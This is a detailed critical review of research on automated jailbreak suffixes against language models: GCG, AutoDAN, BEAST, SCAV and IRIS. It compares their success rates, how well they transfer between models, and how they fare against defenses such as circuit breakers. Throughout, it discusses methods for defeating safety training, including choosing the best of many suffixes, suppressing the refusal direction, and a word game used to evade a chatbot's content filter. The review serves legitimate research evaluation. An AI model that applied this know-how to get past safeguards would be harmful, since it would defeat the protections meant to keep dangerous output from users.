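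The ensemble figures also show that the strings tended to succeed on the same requests. If their successes on GPT-4 had been independent, the three rates in the table would have combined to about 65 percent, even without the second Vicuna suffix, but the ensemble rate was 46.9 percent. GPT-4 apparently resisted some requests whatever the suffix, so more strings of the same kind would have brought diminishing returns.

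Zou and colleagues counted successful attacks more leniently for PaLM-2, the Google model behind the Bard chatbot, than for the other models. They used settings that made its answers vary, took eight answers per attempt, and counted a success if any of the eight complied. The GPT and Claude models gave one answer each, with randomness turned off. Under the eight-answer rule, a score of 36.1 percent could mean that as few as 4.5 percent of the individual answers were harmful. The ensemble used four strings, which allowed up to 32 answers per request, so PaLM-2's 66.0 percent is not comparable with GPT-4's 46.9 percent.

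Joining the three suffixes raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4 to 79.6 percent but lowered it on GPT-4. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with requests for clarification.

Adding the Guanaco models seems to have raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 percent. On GPT-4, the suffix optimized on all four models did slightly worse than the better Vicuna suffix. These differences could come from the choice of source models or from chance, since there was only one run on the four models and two on the Vicuna pair.

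Zou and colleagues also tested open models and reported success rates near 100 percent on several that were not used in the search. One of these, Pythia, complied almost as often when the request just told it to start with "Sure here's", so it had little resistance to begin with. The rate on ChatGLM was noticeably lower. It's unclear what the charted rates measure, because the text describes them as the best of three suffixes and the caption describes them as an average.

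Some of the paper's successes needed human help. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work. The paper's opening illustration shows Claude 2 producing a plan to destroy humanity, but the suffix only worked after the researchers had set up a word game that swapped key terms in the request. They also noticed what looked like a content filter in Claude's chat interface, which the word game seemed to evade.

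### Why the suffixes transferred

The paper's main possible explanation for the high success rates on GPT models is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it something like a small copy of GPT-3.5. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues therefore suggested that the low success rate on Claude 2 might not mean the model was safer in general. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes found on the copies worked better on the originals.

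The paper's table supports this explanation only in part. The ensemble did best on GPT-3.5, as expected. But the effect should be clearest for the suffixes found on Vicuna alone, and the better of these did about as well on GPT-3.5 (34.3 percent) as on GPT-4 (34.5 percent). It also reached 31.7 percent on Google's PaLM-2, though with eight answers per request. Kolter later said that ChatGPT data could not explain the success on other models, and thought it more likely that the models had learned the same odd patterns from similar web text. Another co-author, Nicholas Carlini, gave a similar explanation in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*. Both were offering hypotheses, and the paper has no experiment that compares ChatGPT data with similar web text as the cause.

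Some suffixes may also have transferred because they were partly readable. Zou and colleagues noticed that one contained what amounted to an instruction to repeat the first sentence with the word "Sure", which is close to the response the search was designed to elicit. Any model that follows instructions could act on that. They had the impression that such fragments became more common when the search used more requests and more models, though other successful suffixes looked like nonsense.

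Five commercial models and a handful of open ones were a small sample for a general claim about transfer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later found that transfer was inconsistent among 13 open models.

### Kinds of harm

AdvBench covers many subjects, including cybercrime, discrimination, misinformation and weapons. Zou and colleagues reported a single success rate across all of them, so their results do not show whether any suffix was a domain-wide jailbreak. The only hint is their remark that models could still hesitate over requests involving extreme harm, even with a suffix attached.

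Later results suggest that the attack's success rate can depend heavily on the type of request. Tan and colleagues ran GCG against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, and succeeded on 4 percent of AdvBench requests but 12 percent of harmful coding requests. On a much smaller Llama model, the rates were 40 and 63 percent. Tan and colleagues suspect that models have more trouble recognising harmful intent in a programming task. But the coding requests came from a different source and may simply have been milder.

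### After publication

Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected some of the printed strings to stop working. Science News later reported that the developers had updated their chatbots to resist the strings. But Kolter told Metz that "you can create as many of these attacks as you want". The data support this for suffixes aimed at Vicuna, where 99 of 100 single-request searches succeeded. The evidence that new searches would also keep producing suffixes that transfer to commercial models was much weaker, because it came from only three runs.

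Suffixes of this type are less effective against newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 100 requests from another test set, with GCG and without a suffix. Each request got 15 tries each way and counted as a success if any try worked. On GPT-3.5, GCG succeeded on 99 percent of requests, against 56 percent without a suffix. The rates on GPT-4o were 15 and 7 percent. On Claude Sonnet 4, GCG succeeded less often than the requests without a suffix, at 2 percent against 5 percent.

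Poor transfer is only part of the explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B also resisted attacks when Tan and colleagues searched for suffixes directly on the model. The success rate on AdvBench was 4 percent, but they kept their searches short to save computing, which may explain the low rate as much as the model's resistance does.

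## The 13-model test that found inconsistent transfer

To test transfer on a larger sample of models, Meade and colleagues reran the GCG search and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open chat models. They posted the results in April 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics published an expanded version in August 2025 under a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Both versions report that the suffixes transferred to some models but hardly ever to preference-optimised ones.

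### Models, requests and scoring

Six of the 13 models were preference-optimised: Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), Google's Gemma 2B and 7B, and the α and β versions of Starling 7B. The other seven were Vicuna and Guanaco in two sizes each, Koala, MPT and OpenChat, none of which had received preference-based safety training.

Meade and colleagues randomly drew 25 requests from a 50-request subset of AdvBench that leaves out its many near-duplicates. They used these 25 requests in every search and in the main transfer tests. This reuse should, if anything, favour the attacker, so it cannot explain a failure to transfer.

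The 13-model test ran GCG three times for each source, which could be one model or several attacked together. Each search could last up to 24 hours and took about 1,730 steps on average, compared with 500 in the 2023 paper. Weaker results are therefore unlikely to be due to too little searching.

The researchers used Meta's Llama-Guard classifier to judge the responses. As a check, they rated 256 responses by hand and compared their ratings with the classifier's. Cohen's kappa was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

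They reported how much the suffix raised the success rate:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without}}\big).$$

The subtraction matters for a model like Koala, which gave harmful answers to 32 percent of the AdvBench requests with no suffix. Negative differences count as zero, which can only raise the averages and make the attack look more effective. With three suffixes and 25 requests, one extra harmful answer adds 1.3 points to the average.

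### Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco

The first test used three sources from the 2023 paper: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models with both Guanaco models. The table gives the average gain in percentage points for the two Vicuna-only sources.

| Target | Suffixes from Vicuna-7B | Suffixes from both Vicuna models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B, Gemma 2B and 7B, Starling-β | 0.0 | 0.0 |
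| Starling-α | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| OpenChat | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| MPT | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Guanaco-7B | 13.3 | 24.0 |
| Koala | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.7 | 72.0 (source) |
| Vicuna-7B | 65.3 (source) | 66.7 (source) |

The suffixes raised the attack success rate by no more than a few points on any of the six preference-optimised models, and those from the third source did no better. Transfer to the fine-tuned models was also inconsistent. The suffixes had almost no effect on OpenChat, and those that broke Vicuna-7B failed on Vicuna-13B. Suffixes found on Vicuna-13B alone did not raise the success rate on Vicuna-7B. Suffixes found by attacking both models at once worked on both, but did only somewhat better on other models.

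Meade and colleagues also tried their suffixes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suffixes from the two Vicuna models raised GPT-3.5's rate by 37.3 points on average, much as in 2023. On GPT-4, the average increase was no more than 1.3 points for any source model. The team gave these results little weight because OpenAI might have patched the models against such strings and might run hidden filters. This is a good reason to be cautious about GPT-4's resistance, but it doesn't explain why the attack transferred to GPT-3.5, a preference-optimised model.

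### Preference-optimised models as sources

Vicuna may have been a poor model for finding suffixes that work on better-protected models, so Meade and colleagues also searched on the six preference-optimised models. The table again shows average gains in points, with source models as rows and target models as columns.

| Source | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Starling-α | Starling-β |
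|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 50.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Starling-α | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Starling-β | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |

Suffixes did not carry over between the two sizes of Llama 2 in either direction. The 13B model was hard to break even with full access to its weights. Two of the three suffixes found on it got no harmful answers, so the average of 4.0 points comes from one suffix that worked on 3 of the 25 requests.

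Starling-α is an exception. Suffixes from Starling-β worked better on it than its own did, and those from OpenChat did better still, with a gain of 54.7 points. OpenChat and the Starling models use the same chat template and system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), which may make them similar enough for suffixes to transfer between them. But suffixes from Starling-α did not transfer to Starling-β.

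Starling-β was also a better source than Vicuna. Its suffixes raised the rate by more than 20 points on six of the other twelve models: OpenChat, Starling-α, Koala, Guanaco-13B and both Vicuna models. Meade and colleagues conclude that searching on preference-optimised models does not help suffixes transfer to other such models. That is nearly true for Llama 2 and Gemma, but their figures show that a preference-optimised source can help a good deal with transfer to fine-tuned models.

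Results varied widely between runs of a joint search on both Llama 2 models. Two of the three suffixes did not work on either model. The averages were 18.7 points on the 7B model and 12.0 on the 13B, so the third suffix must have worked on 14 and 9 of the 25 requests, respectively. That suffix was more effective on the 13B model than any found by attacking that model alone, but a single run of the search would probably have missed it.

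### Two other search methods

The inconsistent transfer might have been specific to GCG, so the journal version added two other attacks. BEAST uses no gradients and builds its string token by token, sampling tokens to which the source model assigns high probability and keeping the versions most likely to draw a harmful answer. AutoDAN starts from readable jailbreak texts, repeatedly alters their sentences and paragraphs, and keeps the best versions. The strings found on Vicuna-7B and on the two Vicuna models together again transferred unevenly overall, and very little to preference-optimised models.

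This adds little for BEAST, because its suffixes mostly failed on their source models and so were unlikely to work elsewhere. On new requests, they succeeded 36 percent of the time on Vicuna-7B and 12 percent on Vicuna-13B, while the BEAST paper reported 84 and 68 percent. The AutoDAN test is more informative. AutoDAN's texts succeeded on 47 percent of requests on Vicuna-7B, compared with 98 percent in the original paper. When moved to other models, they succeeded on 97 percent of requests on Guanaco-7B but never on Llama 2 7B.

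### Replicating the 2023 result

Meade and colleagues say their findings do not contradict the 2023 data. To show this, they repeated part of the original experiment using its original method. They searched for suffixes on the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models for 500 steps, with 25 random AdvBench requests, and tested them on 388 others. They judged success with the string match they attribute to the 2023 paper, and reported the best of three suffixes. The figures are success rates in percent.

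| Target | Meade and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 94.6 | 89.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 83.2 | 95.5 |
| MPT-7B | 87.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | not reported |

They infer that the two papers disagree about transfer because of the models tested, rather than differences in setup or scoring. The Llama 2 row supports this well, since the success rate was still zero with the lenient judge, the repetitive requests and the best of three suffixes. When they switched the judge in their main experiment to the string match, suffixes from the three 2023 sources still gained at most 1.3 points on either Llama 2 model.

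The search had used Guanaco-7B and both Vicuna models, so the high rates on those models show that a suffix can work across requests on its source models, not that it transfers to new ones. Among the other rows, only MPT and Llama 2 were not used in the search, and the suffix transferred to one and failed on the other.

### The direct attack on Llama 2

In the 2023 paper, a suffix found on Llama 2 7B worked on 84 percent of new requests to the same model. Meade and colleagues report an average gain of 29.3 points for what looks like the same attack, starting from zero because the model refused every request without a suffix. An appendix to their preprint, omitted from the journal version, helps explain the gap. It reports a rerun of the direct attack with random AdvBench requests, the string match and 500 steps. The table combines the rerun's results with the main results, in percent.

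| Requests | Judge | Figure reported | Requests used in the search | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Llama-Guard | average of three | 29.3 | 26.7 |
| Varied | string match | average of three | 44.0 | not reported |
| Random | string match | average of three | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Random | string match | best of three | 84.6 | 59.7 |
| Random, 2023 paper | any attempt to comply | one suffix | 88 | 84 |

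On the requests used in the search, reporting the best suffix instead of the average adds the most, about 35 points. Changing the judge adds about 15. Switching from varied to random requests adds only six, but the search in that row was also much shorter, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

These differences account for nearly the whole gap on requests used in the search. On new requests, even the best suffix fell 24 points short of the 2023 figure. Meade and colleagues attribute this to which 25 requests were drawn, citing the large spread between runs (a standard deviation of about 20 points). A lucky run in 2023 could also explain the shortfall. On Vicuna-7B, their best suffix reached 93 percent on new requests, close to the original 98, but the average was 76. The 2023 figures seem to be about what a good run can achieve, and a typical run does considerably worse.

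### Fine-tuned against preference-optimised models

To test whether the type of training explains which models resist the triggers, Meade and colleagues made three safety-trained models from the Llama 2 7B base model, which has had no chat training. They fine-tuned one on answers written by Llama 2 Chat, another on general instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, and the third on answers a model generated by following written guidelines.

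On plain requests, all three fine-tuned models looked safe, giving harmful answers 0.2, 2.1 and 4.8 percent of the time on average across five benchmarks. Llama 2 Chat never did, and Starling-β did 1.0 percent of the time. After only 100 steps of GCG, the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned models but did not raise it on Llama 2 Chat 7B or Starling-β. Suffixes from other models also transferred to the fine-tuned models more often.

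The model trained on Llama 2 Chat's answers has the same base as Llama 2 Chat and refuses plain requests about as often, but it had almost none of the original's resistance to the search. A developer who tests only with plain requests could not tell the two models apart. Meade and colleagues therefore warn against claims that a few safety examples make a model safe, and recommend including automated attacks in any evaluation.

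It is less clear that preference optimisation itself makes the difference. In their only controlled test of this explanation, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3B model on the same dataset, one by ordinary fine-tuning and the other by DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The DPO copy broke as fast as the fine-tuned one, and its suffixes did about as much damage. This result counts against the explanation, although Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly, and they may be right.

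The commercial developers' models differ in much more than this one step. Before release, people attacked several of them extensively by hand so that the developers could fix the weaknesses they found. Meade and colleagues name data and scale as other possible causes. The two groups also overlap when attacked directly. Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, both preference-optimised, gained 50.7 and 44.0 points from their own suffixes, while the fine-tuned Vicuna-13B gained 41.3.

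The system messages may matter too. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat ran with a system message instructing them to be safe and avoid harmful content. The messages for Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT didn't mention harm. This could help explain why OpenChat, a fine-tuned model, resisted the Vicuna suffixes. But system messages can't fully explain the results, because Gemma resisted without one, and the three models made from the Llama 2 base were easily jailbroken even though their training had included Llama 2's safety message.

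### Other benchmarks and kinds of harm

Suffixes often failed on other models, but many worked on requests quite unlike those used to find them. Meade and colleagues tested the suffixes found with the 25 AdvBench requests, on the same model, against 25 other AdvBench requests and four other test sets: 178 requests for hate speech, 40 on controversial topics such as vaccination and immigration, 100 covering ten malicious aims such as theft and tax fraud, and 100 from the HH-RLHF dataset. The table gives average gains in points for seven of the models.

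| Model | AdvBench, used | AdvBench, new | Hate speech | Controversial topics | Malicious aims | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 65.3 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 33.0 | 24.3 |
| Guanaco-7B | 54.7 | 73.3 | 54.9 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 26.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 41.3 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 17.7 |
| OpenChat | 53.3 | 49.3 | 23.6 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 50.7 | 65.3 | 48.5 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 36.7 |
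| Gemma-7B | 44.0 | 42.7 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 41.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.3 | 26.7 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 6.7 |

On Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, the suffixes worked on hate speech and controversial topics about as well as on the requests they were built from. This is better evidence of universality across requests than the 2023 paper's, because the requests contain fewer near-copies and come from several sources. The suffixes probably scored higher on new AdvBench requests only because those 25 were easier.

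Meade and colleagues present this as a weakness of fine-tuned models, but Gemma-2B shows the same pattern. Gemma-7B does not, as its suffixes worked well on malicious aims but lost about three-quarters of their effect on hate speech. A suffix can therefore work on a model in one harm domain and largely fail on the same model in another. Suffixes for the fine-tuned OpenChat also lost more than half of their effect.

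Scores on the HH-RLHF requests are low partly because some of those requests are harmless, such as a question about which country the Dutch live in, and no suffix can produce a harmful answer to them. Vicuna-7B's possible gain on malicious aims is also limited, because the model already gave harmful answers to 35 percent of those requests without a suffix.

These results don't establish a domain-wide jailbreak. The test sets don't cover a dangerous technical field in depth, and Llama-Guard did not check whether answers were useful, so it could flag a toxic but irrelevant reply as harmful. It was also given only the first 64 tokens of each answer, enough to tell whether the model refused but not whether any instructions were complete. In one published example, Starling-α's suffix made Starling-β answer a request about shoplifting with a guide to *avoiding* theft, under the heading of a Polish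 translation. In another, Gemma-7B explained how to steal from a shop, but in the voice of Yoda. The requests were also similar in length and style, so the suffixes might do worse on longer ones.

### "Reliably" and "consistently"

In footnotes, Meade and colleagues define GCG as unreliable if most runs fail to find a good suffix, and transfer as inconsistent if a suffix from a given source model fails on most other models. They set no threshold for a "good" suffix or a successful transfer, though they call a transferred gain of about 20 points "quite significant". By that standard, suffixes from Starling-β transferred to six of the other twelve open models, and those from the Vicuna models transferred to one or two.

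They also write that they "do not claim non-existence of triggers that transfer to APO models" (APO is their abbreviation for preference-optimised). Three suffixes per source are too few to show that no such triggers exist. If one in five suffixes from a source transferred to a given target, there would still be about a 50% chance that none of the three did.

The results are much stronger when pooled. None of the 45 suffixes from 15 other sources got Llama 2 7B to give a harmful answer to any of the 25 requests. The same was true of Llama 2 13B. If the 45 were independent draws, we could be 95 percent confident that less than about 7 percent of such suffixes work at all on Llama 2 7B. Suffixes from the same source are not independent, so the true limit is higher, but transfer to these two models was clearly rare.

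The preprint's title overstated this result and confusingly used "universal" to mean transfer between models. Meade and colleagues' results largely supported Zou and colleagues on universality across requests. The journal version dropped "universal" from the title and the main claim, which became that suffixes "are not consistently transferable".

Researchers still describe the evidence differently. In October 2025, Ball and colleagues, including Kolter, called transfer to new requests and models "surprising and empirically well-established" and said it happens often. That description fits the 13-model test's results for targets like Koala, but not for Llama 2.

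## Suffixes made for one request that worked on many

The 13-model test used only three suffixes per source, so it could easily have missed a rare suffix that transfers well. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, made 50 per source and looked for the best one. Zou and colleagues and Meade and colleagues had optimised each suffix on 25 requests at once, because researchers commonly believed that a suffix optimised on one request would work only on that request. Huang and colleagues instead optimised each suffix on a single request and then tried it on all the others.

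### Three ways to score 50 suffixes

The experiment ran GCG once for each of 50 AdvBench requests on each of five open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and two versions of Mistral. It then tested every suffix on all 50 requests, which makes 2,500 combinations for each pair of source and target models. The target model gave one answer per combination, with randomness turned off, and Llama Guard 2 classified the answer.

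Write $J_{ij}=1$ if the suffix made for request $j$ gets a harmful answer to request $i$, and $J_{ij}=0$ if it does not. With $N=50$, the three measures are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{own}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}J_{ii},\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}J_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_{j}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}J_{ij}.$$

The own-request rate is how often a suffix works on the request it was made for. The average rate is the success rate an attacker could expect from a suffix picked at random and used on every request. The best rate is the success rate of the suffix that works on the most requests.

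The own-request rate should be the highest of the three. If GCG always found a working suffix when one exists, it would find one for every request that the best suffix works on, so the best rate could not exceed the own-request rate.

### The reversed order

On all five models, the best suffix succeeded more often than suffixes made specifically for each request. The table gives success rates in percent, with each suffix tested on the same model it was made on.

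| Model | Each suffix on its own request | Best of 50 on all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 34 | 88 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Vicuna | 54 | 80 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 22 | 82 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 20 | 92 |

*Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 2, where suffixes worked on the request they were made for 40 percent of the time. Strong suffixes were rare, and Huang and colleagues report that fewer than a tenth were universal and transferable. On Llama 3, the best suffix worked on only 9 of 50 requests.

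The result helps explain a puzzling finding from 2023, when single-request suffixes worked on 56 percent of requests to Llama 2 and one suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84 percent. A search over many requests is evidently not necessary for a rate that high, since the best of 50 single-request suffixes also reaches it. But 50 single-request searches take at least twice as many model runs as one search of the same length on 25 requests, not counting the runs needed to test the suffixes.

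Huang and colleagues also say that the average suffix beat the own-request rate, which would reverse the expected order, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If only four of the 50 Llama 2 suffixes were strong, at 88 percent each, the other 46 would have to average 29 percent for the overall average to reach 34 percent. An appendix table lists a mean of 1.37 for Llama 2 suffixes. Whether that is a percentage or a count out of 50 requests, it is far below the own-request rate, as are the means for the other four models in the table. The finding that the best suffix beats the tailor-made ones is solid.

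### Choosing and scoring on the same requests

In this first experiment, Huang and colleagues used the same 50 requests to pick the best suffix and to score it, which inflates its score. Luck cannot explain the whole gap, because if every Llama 2 suffix had a true success rate of 34 percent, the chance that any of 50 suffixes would reach 88 percent on 50 requests would be negligible.

They also tried the best Llama 2 suffix on 50 harmful requests from a different dataset. Its success rate on Llama 2 fell only from 88 to 80 percent, and no rate on the other four models fell by more than eight points.

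### Why a borrowed suffix can beat a tailor-made one

Huang and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that GCG is a poor optimiser whose results vary a lot between runs, so picking the best of 50 exploits lucky runs. When they restarted the search from ten random starting points, the number of requests each suffix worked on did vary widely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides independent evidence from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. On one small model, the attack worked about as well when GCG's gradient-guided choice of tokens was replaced with a random one (33 percent against 25).

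The second explanation is that searching on some requests produces better suffixes than searching on others. Huang and colleagues ranked the 50 requests by how well their suffixes worked in one run on Llama 2, then repeated the search from other starting points. Suffixes from the top five requests still worked significantly better than those from the bottom five.

Their third explanation is that the search objective is at fault. Aiming at a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is" may lead the search to a bad solution for one request that it would avoid for another. Huang and colleagues infer this from the claim that the average suffix beats the own-request rate, which is the doubtful half of their result. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) provides better support by changing the objective. It removed two constraints from the search, including one on the pattern of the response, and the overall success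 rate of suffixes moved from Llama 3 to other models rose from 18.4 to 50.3 percent.

Some of the best suffixes failed on the request they were made for. On Llama 3, the best suffix reached 18 percent overall but failed on its own request, while no suffix that succeeded on its own request got past 6 percent. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on their own request but worked on others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) confirmed on other models that single-request suffixes differ greatly in how many requests they work on.

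### Held-out results with a new objective

Huang and colleagues suspected that the strong suffixes switch off refusal in general, so they added a term to the search objective that penalises activation along the refusal direction. Their method, IRIS, also replaces the stock opening with the answer the model gives when the researchers erase that direction.

On Llama 3, IRIS raised GCG's success rate on the request each suffix was made for from 2 to 58 percent. The suffixes were only slightly weaker when IRIS went back to the standard target opening, so the refusal term probably accounted for most of the improvement.

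For the next test, they chose the string that worked best, out of 50, on one set of AdvBench requests and scored it on 50 other requests. They searched for all the strings on Llama 3, using GCG, AutoDAN (which rewrites a readable jailbreak text) and SCAV (a version of AutoDAN guided by a classifier that reads the model's activations). The last two columns are for models with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Figures are success rates in percent.

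| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3, circuit breakers | Mistral, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 | – | – |
| IRIS with GCG | 22 | 22 | 30 | 86 | 74 | 90 |
| AutoDAN | 56 | 60 | 14 | 72 | 34 | 70 |
| SCAV | 60 | 70 | 54 | 72 | 10 | 66 |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 76 | 86 | 52 | 90 | 46 | 56 |

Choosing the prompt for its high score did not inflate the 76 percent on GPT-4o by much. According to the 2024 workshop version of the paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the same prompt had scored 82 percent on the requests used to choose it.

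OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were somewhat harder to jailbreak. The best readable IRIS prompt worked on 54 percent of requests to o1-mini, 48 percent to o1-preview and 66 percent to o3-mini. It worked on 90 percent of requests to DeepSeek's reasoning model.

Success rates fell when Huang and colleagues switched from the repetitive AdvBench to 200 requests from HarmBench. The readable prompts succeeded 56 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 26 percent on GPT-4, 43 percent on o1-mini and 25 percent on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. The Llama 3 rate is still ten times the 2.5 percent that the developers of circuit breakers reported for GCG with full access to the protected model.

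How much work the attack takes is less clear. Huang and colleagues write that the attacker needs only one query per harmful request. But they define the best suffix separately for each source-target pair, and finding it that way takes 2,500 harmful queries to the target before the attack begins. They do not specify whether they chose the suffixes for the held-out tests by results on the target or on Llama 3.

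They also call their rates lower bounds, because their judge, Llama Guard 2, missed some harmful answers, such as fake news articles. The rates would be lower bounds only if the judge never marked harmless answers as harmful. Some of the answers they print as successes look harmless or irrelevant. One describes a machine that reads minds, and another answers a request about hacking a government database with a script for a Covid conspiracy show. The choice of judge also changed the HarmBench rates by up to 15 points.

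### Readable prompts and gibberish

On GPT-4o, the new objective added 20 percentage points with either search method, raising GCG from 2 to 22 percent and AutoDAN from 56 to 76 percent. Switching from GCG to AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts, added 54 points with either objective, so most of the 76 percent comes from using readable prompts.

AutoDAN and SCAV both start from a jailbreak text that a person wrote, and Huang and colleagues call such attacks partially automatic. They do not report how well that text works by itself, so their results don't show how much the search contributed and how much the human author did. A model may comply with a readable prompt because it follows the instructions in it, as it would with any handwritten jailbreak. The 76 percent figure is good evidence that one fixed text can work on most AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence about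 strings produced by automated search alone, for which the relevant figure is 22 percent.

Gibberish suffixes sometimes worked better than readable ones. On both models with circuit breakers, IRIS did better with GCG, which produces gibberish, than with AutoDAN, by 28 and 34 points. On a small Llama 3.2 model, however, *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) found that readable suffixes raised the success rate from 6 to 20 percent, while meaningless ones raised it to 12 percent.

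### The 13-model test again

Meade and colleagues reported the mean of three suffixes per source, while Huang and colleagues reported the best of 50, so both results can easily be true of the same model. If four suffixes in 50 are strong, a sample of three will contain none of them 78 percent of the time. If the sample does contain one that works on 90 percent of requests, and the other two always fail, the mean is 30 percent.

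Testing AutoDAN prompts only on the requests they were made for would suggest that they do not transfer from Llama 3 to GPT-4o. When Huang and colleagues ran that test, only 2 percent of the prompts succeeded on GPT-4o, but the best of the same 50 prompts succeeded on 56 percent of new requests.

For plain GCG, the two studies agree about the most resistant models, even by Huang and colleagues' more generous measure. Huang's group tried 200 suffixes from four other models on Llama 2, and none worked on more than 2 of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, none of the 200 suffixes from other models worked on more than one. In the same table, suffixes from Llama 3 reached 94 percent on Vicuna, so the search did produce strings that transfer well, but not to Llama 2 or Llama 3.

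The pattern for OpenAI's models is similar. On GPT-3.5, the best suffix from each of the five sources worked on 50 to 92 percent of the requests used to choose it. On GPT-4o, none of the 250 suffixes worked on more than 6 percent of requests. Even trying all 50 of the Llama 3 suffixes got harmful answers to only 2 percent of new requests.

IRIS conflicts with a strong reading of the 13-model test. It found unreadable suffixes on Llama 3 that worked on 22 percent of new requests to GPT-4o and 86 percent of those to GPT-3.5. But Meade and colleagues had not ruled out such suffixes or tested the objective IRIS used. Llama 2 also mostly withstood IRIS. Suffixes from Llama 3 worked on Llama 2 for 8 percent of the requests they were made for, compared with at least 82 percent on Vicuna and both versions of Mistral.

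### What an attacker needs to know

An attacker can make many suffixes, test them and keep the best, so the most relevant measure is the best suffix's success rate on held-out requests. If failed attempts carry no penalty, the attacker can try every suffix on each request and succeed more often. Huang and colleagues tested 50 readable prompts on o1-mini and got 538 harmful answers from what appear to be all 2,500 combinations of prompt and request, an average of 22 percent. The best prompt worked on 54 percent of requests, and 88 percent of requests got a harmful answer with at least one of the 50. The number of prompts tried can also change which attack ranks higher. On GPT-4o, IRIS beat SCAV with one prompt (76 to 60 percent) but lost with all 50 (86 to 92 percent).

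A claim that suffixes from one model generally work on another needs the average success rate over many suffixes, along with the spread. The highest rate is weak evidence because it rises with the number of suffixes tried, so two models can look very different only because researchers tried more suffixes on one of them. For a claim that a model is safe from transferred suffixes, the highest rate among a large, stated number of suffixes is a better test than the average, which can be near zero even if a few suffixes work.

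### Later attacks and newer models

Two 2026 studies test parts of these findings, though neither reports how well the best of many single-request suffixes works on held-out harmful requests. In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes found on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The generator produces new suffixes without seeing the request. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it succeeded on 5 percent of requests with one suffix per request, 73 percent with 25 and 96 percent with 100.

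Those figures are close to what independent tries would give if each had a 5 percent chance of success (72 percent after 25 tries and 99 percent after 100). Rajput and colleagues also conclude that the suffixes are weak individually and strong only as a collection. So a 96 percent success rate does not mean that the generator produces universal suffixes.

With 100 tries per request, the generator also succeeded on 45 percent of requests to GPT-4o. A success rate of 0.6 percent per try would produce that figure if all requests were equally vulnerable. So would a judge that wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of harmless answers as harmful. Four researchers rated a sample of successful answers as quite harmful, but those answers came from Mistral, not GPT-4o.

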